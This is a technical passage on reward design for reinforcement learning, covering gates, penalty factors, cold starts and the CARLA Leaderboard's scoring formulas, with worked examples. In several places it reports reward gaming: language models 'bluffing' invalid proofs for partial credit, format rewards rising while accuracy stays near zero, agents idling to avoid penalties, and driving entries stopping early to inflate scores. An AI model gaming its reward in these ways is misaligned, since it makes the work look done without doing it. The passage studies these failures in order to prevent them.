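0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if the proof is correct, and 0 otherwise

With this hard gate, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 45.65 percent of the test problems. It solved 41.30 percent with a soft gate, which allowed some reward for wrong proofs, and 39.13 percent with a plain weighted sum.

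Tu and colleagues argue that a soft gate rewards bluffing. The question states the claim to be proved, so a model can copy the conclusion and pad it with invalid steps that read well. With no gate, 34.2 percent of incorrect responses had a reasoning score of 3 or more, compared with 18.7 percent under the soft gate. The argument is convincing, but the evidence is limited. The test set had only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead over the soft one is about two problems. The hard gate's results ranged from 20 to 22 problems solved across random seeds.

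Two differences help reconcile these results. In GR3, the hard gate switched on a penalty, so a response could lose reward by improving, whereas in H²R it switched on a reward, so crossing the threshold always helped. The measures also differed. A continuous chat score contains information about which of two mediocre responses is better, and a threshold discards it. The judge's verdict on a proof is only yes or no, so to soften it, Tu and colleagues had to reward something other than the verdict, which was how good the reasoning looked.

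In the runs that compared gates, each training prompt also included expert solutions to the first two parts of the problem, which helped the models get through the gate. Without this help, a hard gate might have left the models with too few correct proofs to learn from.

Verma prefers a soft gate, for a search agent that looks up information and answers questions. The agent originally earned a sum of separate rewards for correctness, for citing evidence and for searching efficiently. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its training reward rose while its rate of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 27 to 20 percent. The revised reward was

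F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other terms)

where F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The gate on the other terms is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma's reason for the smooth shape is that a hard gate gives an almost-correct answer no credit for good evidence. The completed ablations (runs that each remove or change one part) do not include a hard gate, so they don't test this. They do include a gate with a constant weight, which did worst of the four variants, and the plain sum, which kept training but performed worse than the gated reward.

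On this evidence, a hard gate suits a check that is naturally yes or no, that the designer trusts, and that the agent already passes sometimes, while a soft gate suits a measure whose intermediate values are meaningful.

Steepness also has to fit the task. Li and colleagues choose α in a short calibration run. They pick the largest value for which a response of average length with the highest task reward in its group still scores at least the group's average in at least 99.9 percent of cases. They used 0.33 for maths and 0.00133 for chat, which is about 250 times smaller. In the maths runs, α = 1 shortened responses a great deal but improved accuracy much less, while values below 0.33 produced longer responses with little or no further improvement.

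### A spacecraft whose rewards open in sequence

Soft gates can also put the stages of a task in order. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft with two arms to catch a piece of tumbling debris. A single policy has to control the spacecraft as it approaches the debris, presses a flat disk against each of two opposite faces, and then stops the debris from rotating.

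The first gate depends on the distance d to the debris:

g_p = σ((0.55 m − d)/0.03 m)

The gate g_p is almost 0 at a distance of 0.95 metres, the farthest starting point, and reaches 0.97 at the intended working distance of about 0.45 metres. It multiplies all the rewards for positioning the arms and pressing on the debris. A second gate, g_c, opens as both disks press firmly near the centres of their faces. One well-placed disk opens it about halfway. Both gates multiply the reward for stopping the rotation, so the spacecraft can't collect that reward by nudging the debris with the tip of an arm.

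At the farthest starting point, g_p is below two millionths and has almost no slope, so the spacecraft cannot learn to approach from the gated terms. It learns this from an ungated reward for closing the distance, which is 2 percent of its maximum at 0.95 metres, 37 percent at 0.70 and 100 percent at 0.45.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues rejected a threshold for this approach reward because the spacecraft could stay anywhere inside it and still collect the reward. They also rejected a reward that keeps rising as the distance shrinks, because it would encourage the spacecraft to ram the debris. A reward that peaks at the working distance avoids both problems. They wanted the gates to change the goal over many small steps, because a hard switch would recreate the abrupt handover between separate controllers that a single policy was meant to avoid.

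They did use hard gates for safety limits. The spacecraft's body must stay below 0.01 metres per second once the arms touch the debris, but it approaches at about 0.1. The resulting violation is about nine times as large as the drift that matters during capture, and a smooth gate would let part of it through during the approach. Because their algorithm scales each violation by the largest ones it has recently seen, the smaller violations would then have little influence. A hard gate sets the capture limit's violation to exactly zero until contact.

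This gate does not multiply the whole reward, so a spacecraft that hovers motionless at its starting point still earns about 12 per step for still arms and steady commands. A completed capture earns more than 50, with both figures taken before a common scaling factor. The policy evidently did not get stuck hovering, since it succeeded in 99.5 percent of 1,000 simulated trials.

The same distance gate also multiplies the commands to the arms, so the spacecraft cannot grab the debris from afar and pull it closer. When Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replaced the reward gates with a plain sum, the success rate fell to 92.1 percent. Removing only the gate on the arm commands gave 97.3 percent, and removing both kinds of gate gave 54.6 percent. These comparisons support using the gates but do not show that a smooth gate works better than a hard one.

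A sequence of gates would normally have a severe cold-start problem, because the last reward depends on every earlier stage. Training therefore began with the spacecraft already at its working distance from debris that was not rotating. The range of starting distances and rotation rates then grew over the first 70 percent of training. Training included close starts throughout, so the policy kept practising the capture while learning the approach.

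### Getting past a cold start

When the reward stays at zero, something other than the gate may be the cause. In Verma's first attempt to train a model on Countdown, a number puzzle, a length limit cut off every response. The reward rose once the model had room to finish. Verma recommends checking for three problems before changing the training method: cut-off responses, a scoring program that fails to find the answer, and groups in which every attempt gets the same score.

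If the zeros are genuine, partial credit is one way to make the reward rise as the agent improves. F1 gives partial credit for answers made up of several words or items, and the overlap between the predicted and correct regions gives it for locating an object in an image. For a maths solution, a designer can reward correct intermediate steps, but only if each one can be checked reliably. Otherwise the agent may collect the partial credit and stop there. Verma describes models that earn a separate reward for putting their answer in the right format. The format score rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, and the total reward makes the run look healthy.

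A warm start changes the agent's starting point and leaves the reward alone. Training a language model on worked examples first can get some of its attempts past the gate. The expert solutions in H²R's training prompts had a similar effect, and the model no longer needed them at test time. For a robot, easy starting positions like the spacecraft's serve the same purpose. Verma warns that gating other terms behind a success that almost never happens recreates the cold start, and recommends worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks before adding such a gate.

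A designer can also bring in the terms in stages. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) trained agents first on the basic task reward alone, then on the full reward, which added secondary terms. The algorithm switched automatically once the policy was doing well by the algorithm's own estimate of future reward. It stored both rewards for every step, so it could reuse experience collected before the switch.

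They tested this on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with an added penalty for effort, and on a simulated mobile robot. The two-stage method matched or beat training on the full reward from the start in almost every Control Suite task. The gains were largest where the penalty had kept agents from learning the task at all, as in the walker's running task. That task's reward includes the floor of one sixth, but even at the lower of the two penalty weights, an average effort of about 6 percent of the maximum in each of the walker's six joints cancels the entire reward for standing still.

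Gradual switching made no substantial difference on the mobile robot. Resetting the policy's network at the switch hurt performance badly on the Control Suite tasks used for that test, so most of the benefit there came from what the agent had already learned. The method did not help with tasks that the agent could not learn even from the basic reward. Freitag and colleagues also cite Pathare and colleagues, who found a three-stage version largely ineffective in their work on automated trucks.

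All of these rewards were sums, but the idea also applies to a gate. The designer can first reward progress alone, r = g, and switch to r = g × q once g is well above zero. By then, better posture or comfort noticeably raises the reward. A floor that shrinks to zero during training is a more gradual version of the same plan.

The last remedy is to leave a basic term outside the gate. A floor already does this in part, because the walker's reward is the same as

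stand/6 + (5/6) × move × stand

and its first term is an ungated reward for standing. The safest term to leave ungated is the one that measures the task itself, since an agent cannot collect it by idling. Verma does this with F1, which pays for a partly correct answer whatever happens to the other terms. The spacecraft's approach reward is similar, because the spacecraft can earn it in full only by arriving. Posture, comfort and format are riskier, and need a weight low enough that collecting them forever is worth less than a beginner's first clumsy attempts at the task.

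Rewarding task performance alone is not always enough either. When Verma removed every reward term except F1, the search agent's training collapsed and the agent began making large numbers of pointless searches. Verma stopped the run at around step 600.

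## Penalties and negative rewards under a gate

Robot rewards usually subtract penalties for jerky motion, wasted energy and similar faults, and a gate can make those penalties counterproductive. In this constructed example, a car earns a reward of 1 per step for moving and loses some of it for jerking and for drifting out of its lane. Its progress p is negative when it goes backwards along the route.

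| Per step | Learner | Skilled driver | Parked car | Reversing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress p | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pay for moving | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jerk penalty | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Drift penalty | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total in the bracket | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | −2.0 |

If progress multiplies the bracket, the learner gets 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.20 and the parked car gets 0, so parking scores higher. Making less progress also raises the learner's reward whenever the bracket is negative. At p = 0.3, for example, it would lose only 0.15.

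Stopping also cancels penalties that a stationary car would otherwise receive. Without the gate, a car parked half out of its lane, with a drift penalty of 0.5, would lose 0.5 per step, the same as the learner loses. The gate reduces that loss to zero.

The factor 1 − δ in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, which cuts the reward when the robot breaks a safety limit, has a similar fault. With a task reward r⁺ and a penalty λψ for using power, the robot receives

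(1 − δ) × (r⁺ − λψ)

Straining a joint uses more power but also raises δ, which weakens the penalty just when it should apply. With r⁺ = 1, λψ = 1.5 and δ = 0.25, the bracket r⁺ − λψ is −0.5, and the gate shrinks the loss to 0.375. If the bracket is positive, exceeding the limit still reduces the robot's task reward. But at δ = 1 the penalty is gone, and the reward is the same whether the robot uses a little power or a lot.

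### Two negatives make a positive

The reversing car has progress of −0.5 and a bracket of −2, so it earns +1.00 per step, compared with 0.63 for the skilled driver. Its reward is positive because it is both going the wrong way and driving badly, and driving worse could increase it.

The fix is to clip the gate at zero, g = max(0, p), before multiplying. Clipping the product would not help, because the reversing car's reward of +1 is positive. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) applies the same max(0, ·) to a robot's reward for forward motion. Clipping the gate reduces the reversing car's reward to 0 but leaves the learner's at −0.20, so the designer still has to deal with the negative bracket.

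### Penalties outside the gate

If the penalties are moved outside the gate, they still apply when the car stops, but the cold start gets worse. The learner now gets 0.4 × 1 − 1.5 = −1.10 per step, and the parked car still gets 0. If crashing ends the episode with no further penalty, a learner that crashes after 5 steps loses 5.5, while one that keeps practising for 100 steps loses 110.

Li and Shi (2026) call the first of these outcomes the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained language-model agents on tasks such as system administration, with penalties for specific bad actions. With a penalty but no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. The same pressure exists early in ordinary training. If every attempt at a task fails, only the penalty distinguishes the attempts, and an attempt that does nothing has no penalty.

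Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for the outcome. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with both committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when it trained on the outcome alone. It also issued about three times as many productive commands, but its success rate was about the same, at roughly 10 percent. Li and Shi advise designers to penalise particular actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.

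Ungated penalties can also make an agent put off a task it knows how to do. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a walking robot that received its task reward only at the end of the episode but incurred larger penalties whenever it walked. Discounting gave later penalties less weight. With γ = 0.99, for example, a walk that incurs a discounted penalty of 10 if the robot sets off now incurs only 3.7 if it sets off 100 steps later. The designers added a separate penalty for stalling.

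The relative size of penalties and rewards also matters. In the video game *Pitfall*, penalties as small as 1 point are common, while rewards of 2,000 to 5,000 points are rare. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), clipping, which shrinks the large rewards to about the size of the small penalties, made learning nearly impossible, but scaling all rewards and penalties by the same factor worked.

Some designers phase the penalties in. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) starts them at zero and raises them steadily over the first 10,000 training steps. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains a legged robot to place its feet on a series of targets, also starts some penalties at zero but raises them only as the robot advances to harder levels. *GeCCo*'s schedule seems safer because a robot that learns slowly does not receive full penalties before it can walk.

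Another option is to add a constant that keeps the total reward positive, as *KinTwin* (2025) does for simulated human movement. This removes the agent's reason to end an episode early. But the constant is a survival bonus, and such a bonus kept Mania and colleagues' humanoids standing still.

### Turning penalties into factors

A penalty can instead become a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces what the agent earns for making progress, as in CaRL. The product then cannot be negative, so the lowest reward is zero. The table shows several versions applied to the four cars, where g = max(0, p), j is the jerk penalty and d is the drift penalty.

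| Reward | Learner | Skilled driver | Parked car | Reversing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p × (pay − j − d) | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0 | 1.00 |
| g × (pay − j − d) | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| g × pay − j − d | −1.10 | 0.60 | 0 | −3.00 |
| g × (1 − j) × (1 − d), factors clipped at 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| g × exp(−(j + d)) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| g × (1 − 0.5j) × (1 − 0.5d), j and d capped at 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

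With the simplest factors, in the fourth row, the learner still gets no reward for making progress or staying in its lane, because its jerk penalty of 1.0 makes one factor zero. The learner earns more than the parked car only in the last two rows.

The lunar robot's designers made a related change, replacing each penalty with a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale, so that breaking a limit could shrink that reward but not make it negative. But they added the rewards for low power and smooth actions to the task reward, so a motionless robot receives both in full. Under a progress gate, these terms would have to go inside the bracket or become factors.

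### The exponential form

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a four-legged robot whose gait an operator can adjust while it walks. They worried that heavy penalties would make the robot abandon its task or end the episode early, so they used

r = r_task × exp(0.02 × r_aux)

Here r_task is the sum of the positive rewards for following commands, and r_aux is the sum of the penalties, which are negative. A penalty sum of −10 reduces the reward by 18 percent, and a sum of −50 reduces it by 63 percent. Because the exponential of a sum equals the product of the exponentials, each penalty multiplies the reward by its own factor.

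The form came from Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, who used a coefficient of 0.2 and trained a robot that ran at up to 3.75 metres per second. They wanted the reward to stay positive so that the robot would not learn to end the episode early. The reward can still be negative, because one of their "positive" terms, for the timing of the steps, can fall to −0.09 per foot. If the robot followed its command so badly that the "positive" terms summed to less than zero, heavier penalties would make the reward less negative.

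This form doesn't prevent stalling unless the first factor is zero at a standstill. In Ji and colleagues' reward, matching the commanded speed and matching the commanded turning rate each earn up to 3. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still gets 3 × exp(−1) = 1.10 for speed and the full 3 for turning, which is 4.10 out of 6 before the smaller step-timing rewards. If standing incurs no penalties, a robot that walks perfectly on command earns more than the standing robot only if its penalty sum is above about −1.9. Their robot learned to run anyway, but a designer who wants a progress gate should use a measure such as velocity towards the goal as the first factor.

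Later work on robots and simulated characters has used the form in several ways. *SkillMimic-V2* (2025) multiplies exponential factors for errors in a character's body motion, the motion of the object it handles, and the relation between them. *ExtremControl* (2026), on remote control of humanoid robots, writes every term as a penalty and takes the exponential of their weighted sum, which keeps each step's reward between 0 and 1. Plain sums remain common, as in *Bridging the Gap* (2026) and *Shape Your Body* (2026), which both add penalties to rewards for following commands.

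The exponential never reaches zero, but it can become too small to be useful. A total of −10 in the exponent leaves a reward of 0.00005, and the slope that guides improvement shrinks too. One way to choose the coefficient is to measure an untrained policy's typical penalty sum and divide 0.7 by its absolute value, which makes the factor about one half at the start of training.

### Factors with a lower limit

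Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, limit how much each penalty can take away. They train language models on maths problems, and a wrong answer earns nothing. For a correct answer, another model labels each step of the reasoning as useful, mechanical (routine calculation), redundant, a reversion (needlessly going back on a correct step) or an error. The reward is

S_u × Π(1 − λ_k r_k) × 1/(1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

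S_u is the share of useful steps, r_k is the share of steps with the unwanted label k, and N is the number of steps. The last factor favours shorter answers. The weights λ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors.

Liu and colleagues reject a plain sum because a short answer could make up for poor reasoning, and a plain product because a single kind of fault could reduce the reward to zero. With every λ below 1, no penalty factor can reach zero. Each step has only one label, so their product is at least 0.60, its value if every step is an error. The share of useful steps can still bring the reward to zero.

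A correct answer might have 20 steps: 12 useful, 4 mechanical, 2 redundant, 1 reversion and 1 error. The penalty factors multiply to 0.94, so they remove 6 percent of the reward, while the useful share of 0.60 has far more effect.

Even so, removing the penalty factors lowered average accuracy from 66.35 to 60.86 percent. Small differences in reward may matter because GRPO can magnify them. Removing the useful share lowered accuracy to 58.81 percent. Removing the length factor lowered it to 63.33 percent and increased the average answer length from 5,815 to 7,882 tokens. These tests support keeping all three parts, but they do not compare the bounded product with a sum or an unbounded product.

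### Serious violations

A lower limit on a factor also limits how much bad behaviour can reduce the reward. In the last row of the car table, the roughest possible driving still keeps a quarter of the reward. A car that drives perfectly smoothly but slowly, with g = 0.2, earns 0.20 per step, while one that drives as roughly as possible with g = 1 earns 0.25. Capping the penalty this way may be acceptable for jerk, but it would not be for hitting a pedestrian.

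Collisions and falls should therefore end the episode, so the agent loses all its later rewards. Early in training those rewards may be close to zero, so designers often add a fixed penalty outside the product. Ji and colleagues subtract 10 when the robot's body touches the ground, and CaRL also subtracts its terminal penalty separately. If this penalty were inside the product, an agent that crashed while making no progress would not receive it.

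Ending the episode for every fault can prevent learning. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) introduced the 1 − δ method that the lunar robot uses, and tested it on a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robot learned nothing and scored 0. The paper suggests that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives useful feedback.

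They then kept the full cut-off for collisions and excessive foot forces. For other violations, they raised the maximum probability of losing future rewards from 5 to 25 percent during training. The robot now scored 683 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 593 and 8 percent for a competing method.

A short list of faults that end the episode can work from the start of training. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, ends an episode if the robot's foot shifts on the board, which pushes the robot to plant that foot before it learns to ride. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches on some terminations only later in training.

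### Percentage gains and the need for a cap

In a product, raising any factor by 10 percent raises the reward by 10 percent, so the same absolute gain raises the reward most when it is added to the smallest factor. With the bounded factors, the learner has 0.4 for progress, 0.5 for jerk and 0.75 for drift, which gives a reward of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15. Adding 0.1 to progress raises the reward by 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for jerk and 13 percent for drift. A designer who wants one factor to count for more can raise it to a power greater than 1. If progress is squared, a 1 percent gain in progress raises the reward by about 2 percent.

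This becomes dangerous if progress has no upper limit, because doubling the speed then compensates for halving the comfort factor. Suppose a robot should walk at 1 metre per second, its progress factor equals its speed v, and its comfort factor is exp(−v/5). At the intended speed it earns 0.82. At 5 metres per second its comfort factor drops to 0.37, but it earns 1.84, its maximum reward. Capping the progress factor at 1 makes the intended speed the best choice, because going faster then only reduces the comfort factor.

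*Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) caps its speed factor for this purpose. Its reward for a simulated walker multiplies a forward-speed factor, which levels off around the target speed, by factors for sideways drift and head movement. Without a similar cap on its reward for approaching the target, the lunar robot would keep driving its base forward until its arm no longer had room to reach the target comfortably.

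## When the gate rewards stopping early or punishes necessary waiting

A penalty factor can apply to the progress an agent is making now, or to all the progress it has made so far. In the second case, an agent that makes mistakes can earn more reward by stopping partway. The best-documented example is the driving score of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public contest in which driving programs follow set routes through the CARLA simulator.

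### A score that fell as the car drove on

The comparison of CaRL with Roach used this score, which multiplies route completion by an infraction penalty. Under the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 25.2.

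A car that never sets off scores zero, as it should, but a car partway along its route can score higher by stopping than by continuing. Suppose a car has driven half of a 10-kilometre route without a fault, so it has 50 points. If it drives another kilometre and hits a vehicle, its completion rises to 60% but its score drops to 36.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when parking pays. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, and let I be the factor by which a car's infractions multiply its score in an average kilometre. After completing a fraction x of the route, the car has driven Lx kilometres, so

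score = 100 · x · I^(Lx)

The slope of this curve is

100 · I^(Lx) · (1 + x · L · ln I)

Since I is below 1, ln I is negative. The slope is positive at first and reaches zero at

x = −1/(L ln I)

After that point, every additional metre lowers the expected score. At the peak, I^(Lx) equals 1/e, so the best time to stop is when infractions have reduced the penalty factor to about 0.37, regardless of the car or route.

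For their own car, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 and I = 0.43. That gives x = 0.115, so the car should stop after 1.18 kilometres. It would then score 4.2 by the formula, compared with 0.02 for driving the whole route.

Stopping early gives a higher score whenever the score peaks before the end of the route. This happens when I is below e^(−1/L), or 0.907 for a route of this length. Two collisions with other vehicles in 10 kilometres are enough to bring I below that value.

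### Stopping in the contest

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested this on 20 long validation routes with TransFuser++, a neural network that learns to drive by imitating a rule-based planner. They ran it with and without an instruction to stop after about a kilometre. In the second pair of runs, they left the test town out of the training data. The last column gives a normalised score they propose as a replacement.

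| Training data | Stops early? | Route completed | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.53% | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.47% | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| Without the test town | No | 50.20% | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| Without the test town | Yes | 10.91% | 3.73 | 1.30 |

Stopping at 11 percent of the route multiplied the first car's official score by more than five. The formula predicts an even lower score for the long drives than the car received, probably because the official score is an average over routes, and a few routes with unusually few infractions raise it.

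In the 2024 contest, the team set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres, since L and I were only estimates. The team came second in the track for cars that use sensors without a detailed map. The winners of that track also stopped their car on purpose. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports official scores of 3.93 when the car stopped after 1,300 metres, 4.49 after 1,800, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400. The car stopped only once it was steering almost straight, to avoid being hit by other vehicles in the middle of an intersection.

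Moving the stopping point from 1,800 to 2,100 metres raised the score by 53 percent, while the winner beat the next entry by 33 percent. These numbers are noisy, though. When Renz and colleagues submitted the same car three times with each of the two longer distances, the scores averaged 5.87 and 5.8, with standard deviations of more than 0.8.

None of the good entries completed more than about 18 percent of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. That seems likely, although a car that gets stuck also has a low completion rate.

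In both entries, engineers found the loophole and wrote the rule that stopped the car. The cars had learned by imitation and never trained on the score. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on the score would have the same incentive and might well find a stopping point by itself.

### The 2025 revision

The organisers knew about the strategy. The CARLA Leaderboard explains that participants had discovered it over time, and that it worked because "continuing to move risks higher penalties than staying still". They considered it against the spirit of the contest, and in March 2025 they replaced the penalty. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give the new formula:

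infraction penalty = 1/(1 + Σ c·n)

Here n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the coefficient for that type, which is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate, and let k be the value of Σ c·n for the whole route. After a fraction x of the route, the car's score is

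100 · x/(1 + kx)

The slope is 100/(1 + kx)², which is positive for every x, so the score keeps rising however badly the car drives. The table compares the two formulas for a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route.

| Distance driven | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

A car like this has little incentive to finish, because the second half of the route adds only 1.4 points to its score. The result also depends on the steady rate. Suppose a car has completed 90 percent of its route without a fault and reaches a crossing where it may hit a pedestrian. If it parks, it keeps 90 points. If it finishes, it scores 100 without a collision and 50 with one, so parking scores higher on average when the chance of a collision is above 20 percent. The new formula removes the general reason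 to stop early, but a car can still gain by avoiding one hard stretch near the end.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had suggested a different fix, which multiplies route completion by I, the penalty per kilometre, so that the score rises linearly with x. Under this normalised score, the TransFuser++ cars in the earlier table scored higher by continuing to drive. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses it for validation routes that average 12.4 kilometres, but keeps the official score for two benchmarks with shorter routes.

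Longest6 v2 still uses the compounding penalty (*BLUE*, 2026), and so does Bench2Drive (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). The penalty does little harm on Bench2Drive because the routes are about 150 metres long, so stopping early raises the score only if I is below 0.0013. Routes on Longest6 v2 are about 1.5 kilometres long, which raises that threshold to 0.51. A car with I = 0.43 would get its best score there by stopping after 79 percent of the route. The *Safety2Drive* (2025) benchmark has adopted the new formula.

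### Charging each step for its own faults

The old score encouraged stopping in two ways. A fault with factor p removed a share 1 − p of the points the car had earned, so the same fault removed more points the further the car had driven. Each fault also reduced the points the car could earn over the remaining distance.

A designer can avoid both effects by multiplying each step's progress by only that step's penalties and then adding the results, as the CaRL reward does. If the car that hits one vehicle per kilometre lost 40 percent of each kilometre's reward, it would earn 6 points per kilometre and finish with 60. A later fault could not reduce what it had already earned, so it would never gain by parking.

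CaRL treats a collision more severely than this, ending the episode and deducting 1. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the deduction must be small enough that early in training it does not punish the agent for starting to drive. With a deduction of 1, an inexperienced agent that is likely to crash before covering 1 percent of the route, or 10 metres of a 1-kilometre route, earns more by staying parked. A deduction of 10 would raise that threshold to 100 metres.

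Penalizing only present behavior also has a disadvantage. When a crash ends the episode, the car loses the progress it could still have made, on top of the deduction. That progress is worth up to 100 points at the start of the route but at most 5 after 95 percent of it. The penalty for crashing is therefore weakest near the destination, where the old score made it strongest.

*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses proportional penalties with a cap in its CARLA reward. The car earns the distance it travels along the route. A collision subtracts half of the reward earned so far in the episode, and running a red light subtracts 30 percent, each up to a maximum of 20. A beginner that has earned 6 loses 3 in a collision, so it is still better off than if it had never moved. A car that has earned 100 loses 20, and so does a car that has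 earned 1,000. Because the cap stops the penalty from growing with the length of the route, the car gains by driving on as long as it expects to earn more than 20 between collisions.

### What a red light costs

A car that stops at a red light makes no progress, so a progress gate closes just when the car is doing the right thing. How much reward the car loses overall depends on whether it can make up the lost time.

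Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the road is too long to finish in that time, and the car can earn 1.8 per step with the gate fully open. Waiting 300 steps at a red light then reduces its total reward by 540. It can't recover this by driving faster later, because the gate is capped at 1. If the episode instead ends on arrival, the wait only delays the reward. The same is true of a reward made of progress increments, provided the car has time to finish, because the distance is still there to cover when the light turns green.

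With discounting, delaying a reward can reduce its value almost as much as losing it. Jaeger and colleagues did not reward early arrival directly, because the discount factor already gives the agent a reason to hurry. They trained their CARLA agent at 10 steps per second with γ = 0.99. A 30-second red light lasts 300 steps, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049, so when the wait begins, rewards after the light are worth about 5 percent of their full value.

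| Wait | γ = 0.99, 10 steps per second | γ = 0.999, 10 steps per second | γ = 0.99, 2 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 61% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 seconds | 37% | 90% | 82% |
| 30 seconds | 5% | 74% | 55% |
| 60 seconds | 0.2% | 55% | 30% |

The same discount factor can therefore make an agent patient or impatient, depending on the length of a time step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat it as a warning sign when a paper leaves out either the discount factor or the time step length.

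Discounting at this rate strongly favours running the light. Suppose the car is halfway along a 1-kilometre route and can cover 0.08 percent of the route per step. Driving on at once has a discounted value of about 8.0, and waiting 30 seconds first reduces this to 0.39. If the only punishment is a fixed penalty, it has to exceed 7.6 to make waiting worthwhile.

CaRL's deduction of 1 would be much too small by itself to deter the car from running a red light. But CaRL also ends the episode when the car runs the light, so the car loses the 8.0 as well. Running the light then earns about −1 and waiting earns 0.39, so waiting is better.

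A designer can also raise γ. If the longest necessary wait is N steps, setting γ to 0.5^(1/N) keeps the rewards that follow it at half their value. For 300 steps, γ is about 0.9977. But the agent then has to predict rewards much further ahead, which usually makes training noisier.

### Yielding and blocked roads

At a junction without lights, the car has to judge for itself whether to wait. Suppose the same car can pull out now or wait 3 seconds for a safe gap. Waiting reduces the value of the remaining route from 8.0 to 5.9. If pulling out leads to a crash with probability q, and a crash ends the episode with a deduction of 1, pulling out is worth

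8.0 × (1 − q) − q

This is more than 5.9 whenever q is below 0.23. The car would therefore accept up to a 23 percent chance of a crash to save 3 seconds. With γ = 0.999, the limit falls to about 3 percent.

Knox and colleagues recommend calculating such indifference points and comparing them with the risk that people find acceptable. Few people would accept 3 percent either, so a designer would probably also need a larger crash penalty, and might have to introduce it gradually so that beginners still learn to drive.

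Jaeger and colleagues' trained car was more careful than this calculation suggests. It had fewer collisions with vehicles and pedestrians than any other learned planner they tested in CARLA. One likely reason is that their reward also shrinks when the car is about to hit something, which discourages it from forcing its way into small gaps.

A penalty for every idle step makes waiting even worse. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes a car whose path is blocked by a static obstacle. The car may drive into the obstacle rather than wait, because the idle penalties can add up to more than the collision penalty. For example, with a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty for a 30-second wait is 95. If the crash penalty is smaller than that and the crash ends the episode, crashing gives a higher return than waiting, ignoring any reward the car could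 earn after the wait. A progress gate does less harm here because it reduces the reward to zero but no further.

### Detours, dead ends and searching

Roach's 3.5-metre limit on straying from the route planner's lane makes it difficult for the agent to leave the planned path when that is the right move. The route planner also schedules lane changes at fixed places. If a car in the target lane is in the way, the agent has to stop and wait for it to pass, even on a highway. Often the agent does not stop and collides with the other car.

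Changing the reward was not enough to fix this. The policy's input image also showed the route planner's lane, and the agent kept following it even when the reward allowed it to leave. Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside intersections and gave the agent a wider view. In an early version of CaRL, vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91 per kilometre, but the agent took more wrong turns and its route completion dropped from 94 to 63 percent. Training on much more data later recovered a large part of that loss.

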